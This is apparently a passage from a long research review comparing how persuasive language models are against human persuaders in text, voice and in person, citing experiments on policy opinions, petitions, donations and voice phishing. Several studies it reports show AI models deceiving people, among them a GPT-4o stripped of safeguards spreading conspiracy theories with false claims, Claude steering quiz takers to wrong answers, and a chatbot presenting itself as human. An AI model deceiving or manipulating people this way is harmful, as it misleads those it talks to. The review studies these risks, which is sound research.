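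The measure is weaker, however. Schroeder and colleagues asked people how much they thought their beliefs had changed and how persuasive the message was, instead of comparing their opinions before and after. They then averaged the answers with ratings of how hard the speaker had thought and how rational the speaker's beliefs were. A voice could raise that average without changing anyone's view of the candidate.

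The kind of voice also matters, because a poor one can make a speaker seem colder than a transcript does. In their fourth experiment, Schroeder and colleagues compared a transcript with an authentic voice and with one they labelled "mindless". On a scale that includes warmth and open-mindedness, opponents scored 0.37 with the authentic voice, 0.41 in the transcript and −0.04 with the mindless voice.

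### Canvassers and friends

*The Role of the Face Itself in the Face Effect* (Liu, Zhu and Yuan, 2019) cites a larger field experiment by the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green, who tested ways of getting people to vote. It covered about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, before the 1998 election. Visits from canvassers raised turnout substantially, letters raised it slightly, and phone calls didn't raise it at all.

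Canvassers talk only to people who open the door, and those people may be more likely to vote anyway. Researchers therefore compare turnout among everyone they assigned to a visit with turnout among everyone they didn't, and divide the difference by the share of assigned people the canvassers reached. If turnout is 2 percentage points higher in the assigned group and canvassers reached a quarter of that group, the effect on the people they reached is 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8 points.

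Even then, the result applies only to the kind of people who answer the door, and phone banks reach a different group. Visits and calls may also differ in length, and most people find it easier to hang up on a stranger than to shut the door on one.

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla have studied whether doorstep conversations can reduce prejudice. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Taming toxic talk* that people who exchanged stories with canvassers in fairly short, non-judgmental conversations were less prejudiced in the months that followed. Three of their experiments, on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants and transgender people, involved 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States.

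In the experiment on immigration, some canvassers offered only arguments, while others also exchanged personal stories with voters. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. Conversations that included stories reduced prejudice and opposition to pro-immigrant policies by about 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. Both groups of canvassers met voters in person, so physical presence wasn't enough to produce a detectable effect.

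Canvassers can also persuade people without being at the door. In *Listen for a change?* (2025), Santoro, Broockman and colleagues had professional canvassers talk to 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration in video conversations of about ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser practised skilled, non-judgmental listening.

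The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and the effect lasted at least five weeks. Skilled listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser and made them think more about the issue, but the story was just as persuasive without it.

The canvassers who listened well built more rapport but changed no more minds, which counts somewhat against the idea that a body helps by building rapport. But everyone in the experiment could see a face, so it can't show how persuasive the story would have been in text. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this result and the small advantage of political video as reasons not to expect a large gain from moving human persuaders from text to video.

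Relationships can also make text messages unusually effective, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, who cite research on people who texted their friends before the 2018 US midterm elections. A text has no face or voice, but a friend can ask next week whether you voted. Many such friendships presumably grew out of time spent together, so the research suggests that people can use influence by text that they first gained in person. It doesn't show that bodies are irrelevant to persuasion.

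### Is it just awkward to say no?

Having a body might help a persuader get people to say yes without changing what they think, because refusing someone face to face is unpleasant. Emily Reynolds, a writer for the British Psychological Society, suggests this discomfort as one reason requests work better in person. She also suggests that people may feel more connected in person and so want to help.

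The effect sizes fit the awkwardness explanation. If willingness to do a favour follows a bell curve, and people agree when theirs is above some threshold, then raising agreement from 35 to 78 per cent, as in the proofreading experiment, takes a shift of about 1.15 standard deviations. That is more than ten times the gain from using video in political messages.

However, the proofreading experiment compared a live person with an email, while the video experiments compared a recording with a transcript. None of these studies measured both favours and opinions across the same channels. The gap in effect size could therefore reflect the difference between live people and recordings rather than between favours and opinions.

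Liu and colleagues tested whether people say yes because they picture the look on the other person's face. In a beauty salon, stylists offered 126 customers a $30 membership card, either in conversation or by handing over a booklet. Among customers who had just had a facial, 67 per cent of those asked in conversation bought the card, compared with 14 per cent of those given the booklet. Among customers who had just had a haircut, the figures were 35 and 19 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

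Liu and colleagues think that half an hour of attention to their own faces made customers more sensitive to the stylist's. A small group of customers who chose their own treatments is weak evidence for this. The stylist's face was also not the only difference between the conversation and the booklet, since the stylist asked for an answer out loud. In a later laboratory experiment with simulated video, Liu and colleagues found that expecting a facial reaction was enough to make people more compliant.

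Some evidence from the proofreading experiment doesn't fit. People reported that refusing would be more uncomfortable in person than by email, by 0.82 standard deviations, but the difference in how much they trusted the person asking was 2.86 standard deviations. Both figures are larger than they would be for individuals, because they come from averages of seven people, which vary less. People also gave these ratings after answering the request, so those who had agreed to help may have decided afterward that the person asking must be trustworthy.

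Still, trust in the person asking is a belief. If meeting someone really does raise it that much, physical presence changes beliefs as well as behaviour, though these are beliefs about the person rather than about issues like immigration or taxes.

The evidence on promises also doesn't fit this explanation. If people say yes on the phone only to get through an awkward moment, they should break more of those promises than the ones they make by email, when they have time to think. Conrads and Reggiani found that people kept 51 per cent of the promises they made by phone and 36 per cent of those they made by email at home, though that difference could be chance.

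Voting is even harder to explain by awkwardness, because the canvasser isn't in the polling station and won't see who stays at home. Someone may feel bound by what they said at the door, but that sense of commitment outlasts the conversation and is different from wanting the conversation to end.

Asking in person probably works better partly because refusing is awkward, especially for small favours that people do on the spot. Even an AI with a lifelike face might not benefit from this awkwardness, since people may not mind disappointing a machine.

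## Text-only experiments: language models against human persuaders

Recent experiments contradict reading (a), that text-only AI can barely persuade anyone. Typing with a persuasive model for about 15 minutes moved people's opinions by more than 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with chatting about something else. AI also persuaded people better than expert humans did, though the humans had to type as well.

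### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues published the most thorough comparison of AI and skilled human persuaders in June 2026 and revised it in November. Their four experiments include 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The persuaders were 295 humans and six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Three of the experiments were about British policy proposals, and the researchers told the models to persuade people by giving them information.

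Four kinds of people competed against the AI:

- **Laypeople:** 132 members of the public from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.
- **Tournament winners:** 87 of the best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.
- **Elite debaters:** 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international debating competition, including four world champions. They chose the proposals that everyone would argue for, and were paid for about eight hours of research.
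- **Professional canvassers:** 19 people from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

All but the laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many percentage points each group moved people compared with the active control, and how much further the AI moved them than that group did.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
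|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Even the best human persuader seems to have been less persuasive than the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and the largest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent in the human groups.

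Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. This could mean that rapport does little to change opinions on policy, or that it is hard to build by typing to a stranger.

Rules against pasting in prepared text and typing while waiting for a reply may have slowed the human persuaders down. Hackenburg and colleagues banned pasting so that nobody could use AI-written answers, but a campaign worker who texts voters would normally have a script.

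### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, see how much each one had changed the other person's view, and check what the AI would have written at any point.

After the coaching, they wrote messages that were 19 per cent longer and made 54 per cent more factual claims. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. At 9.7 points, it was the largest of any human group but still 4.1 points below the AI's.

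Slowing the AI down reduced its advantage over the human debaters more than coaching the humans did. In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The AI therefore had much higher throughput, or words delivered in a given time. Hackenburg and colleagues made a version of the AI that waited about as long as the debaters before replying and kept its messages about as short.

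The delay was easy to impose, but language models don't reliably keep to a word limit. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, using this formula:

new target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already finished. If the debaters average 54 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first half of its conversations, its new target is (54 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 48 words. Averaging 48 words over the second half would bring its overall average down to 54.

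The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It scored 4.2 points lower than the AI at full speed.

| Persuader | Words per message | Exchanges | Words per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at full speed | 294 | 6.5 | about 1,900 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 6.4 | about 350 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 4.7 | about 280 |

The last column multiplies the two before it. The two versions of the AI differed only in the limits on speed and length, so throughput almost certainly explains most of the AI's lead over the debaters. The tie also suggests that being human is no great advantage when both sides write at the same pace.

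Slowing the AI down made it seem more human but also made it less persuasive. People rated the slowed version 7.5 points higher for human-likeness on a 100-point scale, and about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned.

### Facts, true and false

Hackenburg and colleagues think that throughput matters because it leaves room for more facts. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The AI made about 37 claims at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in claim density accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. The density of accurate claims alone accounted for 75 per cent. People were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what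 the partner said was inaccurate.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier and larger set of experiments with similar results. In these, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, with no human persuaders. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

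In the same experiments, models told to use deep canvassing, a doorstep method built on listening and exchanging personal stories, did worse than models told only to persuade. In the American immigration experiment, exchanging stories worked for human canvassers, while arguments alone had no detectable effect. Unlike an AI, a canvasser can tell a true story about someone they know, which might explain the difference. But the experiments also differed in country and topic, so the contrast is only suggestive.

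Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word message by the same model. Argyle and colleagues had found no clear advantage for conversation, but these experiments were larger and are better evidence that there is one. However, a conversation also contains many more words than the message, so some of the gain may come from the extra facts rather than from the live exchange that enactivists emphasise.

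False claims can work as well as true ones. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.7 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. Across the three experiments, the models made about 40 claims per conversation. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its power to spread the theories, so some of that power came from false claims.

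Other evidence suggests that claim density is only part of the explanation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) gave newer models the same instruction to provide information and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to help Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, but it cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 nearly in half. Conversations that urged people to do something, such as call a state representative, were more persuasive than others, while those with more named sources and numbers were not.

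*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied three elections and tested the importance of facts by forbidding the AI to use any. Chen, Kalla and Le contrast their own result with this study's, and point out that such a ban could make a model worse at conversation in general, which would exaggerate how much the facts mattered.

The coached debaters are another difficulty for the theory. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent, which implies a rise from roughly 3 claims to between 4 and 5. They then tied with a slowed AI that made about 12. Either each of their claims was more persuasive, or they persuaded people in some way that a count of claims doesn't measure. The effect of throughput is better established, because the researchers controlled the AI's speed directly, whereas the link between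 claims and persuasion is a correlation.

### How recent the AI's lead is

In most older experiments, AI and people were about equally persuasive. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a 2023 review by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments, in which AI and human communicators were about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour. In December 2025, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* still found no consistent difference between language models and people. Such reviews pool earlier experiments, so they lag behind the newest models.

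The first signs that language models could be more persuasive than humans were limited to narrow conditions. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would move towards its side were 81 per cent higher than with a human debater. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Without that information, it had no reliable advantage.

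Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) weakens the earlier evidence that personal information explained the AI's persuasiveness. After fixing a calculation error, they no longer found a statistically significant difference between GPT-4 with personal information and GPT-4 without it. In the experiments on 19 models, tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

Human persuaders might do badly in experiments because they have no reason to try. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested a language model against humans who were paid for success. People took a ten-question quiz for money while a persuader in a chat window steered them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers chose the answer the persuader argued for 67.5 per cent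 of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 59.9 per cent when it was a paid human.

The gap was wider for deception. People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent of the answers right. Claude's arguments for wrong answers lowered that by 15 points, and humans' arguments lowered it by 8. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, and the humans wrote 14. GPT-4 also wrote more than human persuaders, eight sentences for every two of theirs, in an experiment described in UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025).

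Claude's lead in the quiz was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each one after that, which would leave it at about 4 points by the tenth. Once people had seen Claude argue for an answer they were confident was wrong, they followed its advice 60.5 per cent of the time instead of 72.6. When human persuaders did the same, people followed their advice almost as often as before. People may hold an AI's errors against it more than a person's, even when the person is also only text on a screen. A second model, DeepSeek v3, also became less persuasive relative to the humans as the quiz went on, and was no more persuasive than them overall.

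### Typed AI against a face and a voice

In most of these contests, the human persuaders typed, but in two papers by overlapping teams at Yale University, they appeared on video.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with a video at persuading Americans that illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Some people watched a three-minute video of a teacher describing students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. The researchers picked this video because it had worked unusually well before. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in text. On a five-point scale, the video moved people by 0.35 points and the chatbot by 0.36. In a second experiment, a newer Claude model did no better than 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements,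 and did slightly worse on one measure.

By August 2025, the newest models had overtaken human persuaders. Chen, Kalla and Le found that a short video of a human advocate raised the share of people who supported the lower fees by 13.5 percentage points, while typed conversations with four models raised it by 20.3 points on average. All four models, including the weakest, Grok 4, were more persuasive than the video.

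These results are evidence against the idea that text can't compete with a face and a voice. But the advocate in the video spoke for a minute at most, which is 75 to 150 words at an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute, and couldn't answer objections. The chatbots typed a median of 614 words over seven exchanges. So the comparison is between a long typed conversation and a short advertisement. That may be the comparison a campaign wants when deciding how to spend its money, but it doesn't show how the AI would do against the same advocate in a live conversation.

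### Does it matter whether people think they are talking to a person?

Seeing a body leads people to believe, among other things, that someone is there. Researchers can study that belief separately from the body by having an AI write every message and telling some people that the writer is human.

In several experiments, labelling the persuader as a human or an AI made no difference to how persuasive it was. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. It lowered belief in the conspiracy theories by about 10 points, whether people were told they were talking to an AI or to an "expert". Of those told it was an expert, 45 per cent wrote comments showing that they believed it was human and 21 per cent suspected an AI, but leaving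 out the suspicious ones didn't change the result. In the 2025 Yale experiment, the chatbot introduced itself as a human to some people and as an AI to others, and the estimated difference in persuasive effect was 0.00 scale points. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about written messages in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*.

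In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) instead found that Claude was more persuasive when people thought it was human. The participants had negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Talking to Claude lowered their confidence in the theory by 7 points when they knew Claude was an AI, and by about 13 points when they thought it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. They also saw the supposed human as more neutral.

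Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about who is speaking when the subject is their own health, and may have become more wary of AI since the earlier experiment. Part of the difference could also come from which participants the researchers excluded. They left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so the rest of that group may have been unusually trusting. They applied no such filter to the group who knew they were talking to an AI.

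In other experiments, people were easier to persuade when they thought they were talking to an AI. The marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino describes them in *From People to Prompts* (2026). People discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some were told they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote the replies in both cases. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI has either no real opinions or fixed ones, so they saw little point in trying to convince it.

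This reverses one of the usual arguments about presence. Feeling that a real person is there can make people defensive, so an AI may sometimes benefit from not seeming like a person. It doesn't always benefit, as *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a model is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased.

The exercise question was trivial and the COVID-19 beliefs were strongly held, which may be why the two experiments had opposite results. The results also leave some doubt about the AI's lead over the debaters, because Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell people whether their partner was human. In the COVID-19 experiment, compared with a control group, the partner people knew was an AI had about 57 per cent of the effect of the partner they thought was human. If disclosure reduced the AI's 13.9 points by the same proportion,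 its effect would be about 8 points, slightly less than that of the elite debaters. The experiments that found no label effect make so large a drop unlikely, but nobody has repeated the contest with the AI openly identified.

### Getting people to act

Changing what people do may take different methods from changing what they think. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several models could persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. In the first experiment, people who had talked to a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had chatted about something neutral. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely.

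Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the AI's effect on opinions had almost no correlation with its effect on signatures (0.05). Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, raising them by 16.2 points. The best strategy for signatures combined all the methods, including emotional appeals and helping people plan when and how to act, and raised them by 23.7 points.

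Opinions shifted mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from existing supporters, whom the AI prompted to act.

An AI that wins arguments because it can produce 37 claims in a conversation may therefore lose that advantage when it asks for a favour. That would fit reading (d), in which a body matters only for some outcomes, and the experiments on favours between strangers found their largest in-person effects for this kind of request. But the AI did much better than humans in the one experiment that directly compared their ability to get people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, and asked them to persuade people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

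The AI did this mostly with facts about what an individual donation achieves, as instructed. In the petition experiments, that approach had worked better than general information about the issue.

Giving away part of a bonus that arrived minutes ago is easy. Neither experiment shows whether a typed conversation could persuade someone to take a real risk, the situation in which theories about trust and shared danger predict that a body matters most.

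### How long one conversation lasts

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades within a year. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policy proposals. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

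Results from three sets of experiments fit together fairly well:

| Experiments | Time since the conversation or video | AI's effect remaining | Humans' effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) | One month | 36–42% | No human persuaders |
| Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) | Five weeks | 57% | 56% (video) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Five to ten months | 14% | 5% |

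The AI's effects lasted at least as well as the humans'. Under the elaboration likelihood model, they should have disappeared first, because someone facing a rapid stream of claims has little time to consider each one. In the Yale experiment, the teacher's face and voice didn't make his message last any longer than the chatbot's text.

The effect on donations had disappeared when the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later. For both money and opinions, one typed conversation has only a small long-term effect. This supports a weak version of reading (a), but not the argument about bodies, because the human persuaders' effects faded too.

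### How much presence would have to add

None of these experiments tests reading (b), that AI persuades less than a human who is physically present. The canvassers probably learned to persuade people mostly on doorsteps and in shopping streets, and the text-only experiment kept them from using their faces and voices. But the results do show how much more persuasive they would have to be in person to beat the AI.

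The coached debaters moved people by 9.7 points, and the AI moved them by 4.1 points more. To match the text-only AI, the debaters would need to be about 42 per cent (4.1 ÷ 9.7) more persuasive in person than in text. Given the uncertainty in the AI's lead, the figure could be from about 26 to 59 per cent. Weaker persuaders would need larger gains of 55 per cent for debaters without coaching, 86 per cent for canvassers and 174 per cent for laypeople. To match the AI on donations, the canvassers would have to more than triple their effect.

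If political video adds a fixed 2 or 3 points to the effect of a transcript, the same gain would leave the coached debaters behind, but if video doubles the effect, they would be well ahead. A recorded video also leaves out any effect of sharing a room, so it is not absurd to expect 42 per cent from presence, though no experiment on opinions has demonstrated it.

The coached debaters could also say more in person, where they would talk instead of typing. They typed about 32 words a minute. If they spoke at 150 words a minute for half of a 14-minute conversation, they would say about 1,000 words instead of 280. Slowing the AI cut the number of claims it made to a third and reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If tripling the debaters' claims raised their effect by the same amount, speaking would be enough to close the gap with the AI, even if their faces and presence added nothing.

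That estimate assumes that claims cause persuasion and that a debater can recall three times as many facts at speaking speed, and neither is certain. But it shows why comparing in-person debaters with a typed AI wouldn't isolate the effect of physical presence. If the debaters won, it might be because speaking is faster than typing, an advantage they would also have by telephone. Measuring that effect would require the same debaters to make their case both by telephone and in person.

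Speech would also take away the AI's main advantage. An AI can put 294 words on a screen in under a second, but reading them aloud at an ordinary pace takes about two minutes.

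## Experiments with AI that speaks

A voice is the easiest embodied cue to give an AI. In a common setup, one program turns a person's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads the reply aloud. The listener hears pitch, pace and pauses as well as words. Under reading (c), the same AI would persuade more with a voice, a face or a body. If that is right, people should change their minds more when they hear an AI's arguments than when they read them.

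Researchers have compared AI voices with text, with each other and with human voices. Only the comparison with text shows what a voice adds, and the evidence from it is limited. The largest experiments compare one AI voice with another.

### Changing opinions aloud

An AI can shift people's opinions by talking with them aloud. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK to rate how far feminism has gone, from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Three groups then spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes and could interrupt it as they would a person. The model maintained that feminism had not gone far enough with one group and that it had gone too far with another. It had no assigned view with the third. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own opinions.

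Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the AI took that side, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it took the opposite side. On a 0 to 100 scale, those shifts would be 9.6 and 3.8 points. The AI with no assigned view also moved people towards "not far enough", by the equivalent of 3.7 points on the 0 to 100 scale.

The control group had no conversation, so part of each shift could come from chatting with a friendly voice. But the two groups whose AI took sides had the same kind of conversation, and their shifts differed by 13.4 points (9.6 + 3.8). The obvious explanation for that difference is what the AI argued.

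Frantzi and colleagues told the model to hold its position where it could, but did not tell it to persuade anyone. In the experiments on 19 models that typed, those told to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average. The topics and instructions differed too much for a fair comparison, but speaking evidently doesn't make an AI much less persuasive.

GPT-4o's arguments seem to have mattered more than its manner. It praised people's insights or avoided really challenging them in about nine in ten conversations, and Frantzi and colleagues found no link between this flattery and changes of opinion. Only around 40 of the 452 conversations lacked flattery, so the test is weak. The model's use of facts differed more clearly between the two sides. When it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it brought in new evidence or examples in 98 per cent of conversations, and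 it engaged with the reasons of 83 per cent of the people who disagreed. When it argued the other side, those figures were 88 and 25 per cent. The model may have been reluctant to argue that side, or may have had fewer widely accepted arguments to draw on.

People said the AI was about equally persuasive whichever side it took, although one side shifted their opinions more than twice as much as the other. This is a reason to distrust experiments that ask people how persuasive a speaker was, as Schroeder and colleagues did, instead of measuring their opinions before and after.

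### AI voices against text

Marketing researchers have compared talking and typing assistants, with mixed results. *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025) suggests that the quality of the synthetic speech may explain the differences. In its experiment, an assistant recommended a camera to 212 people. The researchers compared text, a standard synthetic voice and a voice with better prosody (the rhythm, stress and pitch of speech).

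The improved voice used prosody that fitted what the listener already knew. If a customer asks how heavy a camera is, a good salesperson answers, "This one weighs three hundred *grams*," stressing the new information. A poor synthetic voice may stress "this" or "weighs", which sounds as if the speaker hadn't heard the question.

People who heard the improved voice had a better opinion of the brand than people who read text. They also found the voice more human and personal, which statistically explained the advantage. This supports reading (c) for well-made voices, but not for voices in general. Schroeder and colleagues likewise found that a poor human voice can do worse than a transcript.

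Persuading someone to choose a particular camera is also easier than changing a settled view on immigration, because someone shopping for a camera has little reason to resist a recommendation.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports an experiment closer to political persuasion. People who discussed a debatable statement with a language model changed their minds more than people who had a neutral conversation, both in text and aloud. But only 24 people took part aloud, too few to settle the matter, and they could see a transcript as they talked, so the experiment did not test voice without text.

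In a better test, each person would type to the AI in a single conversation, and a computer would randomly decide whether the AI's replies appeared on the screen or came through a speaker. The AI's first reply could be identical in both groups. Later replies would diverge as people responded differently, but that would be part of the voice's effect. Researchers would have to measure opinions before and after the conversation, and choose a reply length that listeners would tolerate.

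### One AI voice against another

It is hard to separate a human persuader's voice from their words. Even trained actors struggle to keep gendered habits of speech constant in a live conversation, according to *Researchers used AI phone calls* (Dolan, 2026), a news article about an experiment by the political scientist Ethan Busby and colleagues. An AI can use the same instructions with any voice, so Busby's team used one to phone people.

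The researchers recruited about 4,300 US adults in May and June 2025. Participants first answered three questions each about government spending on defence and on aid to the poor. The AI then called each participant about one of the two subjects. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, adds that the calls lasted two to three minutes and that GPT-4o wrote the replies. The AI asked for the person's view and then argued for the opposite one. It used one of 14 synthetic male or female voices with various accents. The researchers told participants beforehand that they would be talking to an AI.

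Male and female voices were about equally persuasive. An experiment this large would probably have revealed any substantial difference. If half the participants heard each kind of voice, and opinions had a standard deviation of 28 points on a 100-point scale, the margin of error on the difference would be about 1.7 points.

It is less clear how much the calls changed people's minds. Век reports that answers moved towards the AI's side on average, but it doesn't give the size of the shift or mention a control group. If the researchers only compared answers before and after the calls, some of the shift could come from asking the same questions twice. The comparison between voices doesn't have this problem, because everyone in it received a persuasive call.

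The subject of the call made more difference than the voice, since people changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the researchers' own summary, reports one exception, which is that female voices, but not male ones, were less persuasive when they took positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes. According to Век, this effect was small and came from an exploratory subgroup analysis, so it needs a separate test.

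Dolan also mentions two 2015 experiments in which voters tended to prefer political candidates with lower-pitched voices. Preferring a voice is evidently different from being persuaded by the speaker. Much of the theory about embodied cues concerns how people judge a speaker, and the phone experiment suggests that some of those judgements have little effect on whether the speaker persuades them.

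Companies face the same choice of voice when they use chatbots to call customers. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five field experiments with 123,946 automated calls, which found no voice that worked best everywhere. Plain statements did better than questions or rhetorical phrasing, and gentle and stern tones both did better than a flirtatious one. How old the voice sounded made no overall difference, and its gender mattered only in combination with its tone.

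The people who answered these calls were customers, not volunteers in a persuasion study. With so many calls, even a small overall advantage for younger or older voices should have shown up. Jia and colleagues also report that the effects varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether it was a weekday. Those patterns are more likely to include flukes, because dividing data in more ways produces more differences by chance.

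The advantage of statements over questions has little to do with sound, because a typed message could use the same wording. The tests of political and sales calls did not compare a voice with text or with a human caller. Having a voice could therefore greatly affect how persuasive AI is, even if the choice of voice matters little.

### AI voices against human voices

The company Grow Progress, which tests political advertisements, compared AI and human narrators on an advertisement about the price of prescription drugs. Grow Progress' *Can AI Voices Persuade Voters?* gives these results:

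| Effect of the advertisement on | Male AI | Female human | Male human | Female AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting for Democrats | +9 | +9 | +7 | +1 |
| Trusting Democrats on prescription drugs | +13 | +9 | +7 | +4 |
| Linking Democrats with lower drug prices | +17 | +16 | +15 | +7 |

The male AI narrator did at least as well as both humans, and the female AI narrator did worst. The two AI voices differed more than the two human voices did. But the test used only one voice of each kind, so the female AI narrator's poor score could reflect a bad recording rather than anything about AI or women. Busby's team reduced that risk by using 14 voices. Grow Progress also sells tests of this kind, so it benefits if campaigns believe the choice of narrator matters.

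*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, based on a survey of 4,100 US adults. Each participant heard a recording or read a transcript of a voice phishing call, in which a scammer tries to get money or private information by telephone. Some recordings used one of six AI voice systems and others used human voices.

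Overall, 16.5 per cent of people said they would or might do what the caller asked, and the share was highest, at 36 per cent, for a call from a supposed relative in distress. But people risked nothing by saying yes in a survey. People who get such a call in real life might comply more often, because they are frightened and have no time to think, or less often, because many people hang up on unknown numbers.

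Listeners rated the best AI voices about as highly as the human ones, and sometimes slightly higher. They were also poor at telling the two apart. They identified AI voices as AI about 70 per cent of the time but recognised human voices as human only 24 to 46 per cent of the time, so they seem to have been suspicious of callers in general. If listeners take most human callers for machines, being human gives a caller little advantage, at least with strangers.

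*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes another experiment with the same scripts in human and AI voices. Listeners were asked whether the voice was human or AI, not whether they would comply. The findings suggest that the signs people use to judge whether a voice is authentic no longer work well for detecting synthetic speech.

In the survey by Heiding and colleagues, the strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive people found the caller. This is less informative than it sounds, because the same person gave both answers about the same call, and someone who has just decided to comply is likely to describe the caller as persuasive.

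The survey also contains some evidence that a voice doesn't always help. Several of the 12 people Heiding and colleagues interviewed said that something in the sound of the AI callers made them suspicious, and that the same words seemed less artificial as text. A synthetic voice gives listeners more to like, but also more chances to notice a mistake. Twelve interviews can't show how common this reaction is, and neither can the overall compliance rates, because they combine people who listened with people who read.

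### Live calls and borrowed voices

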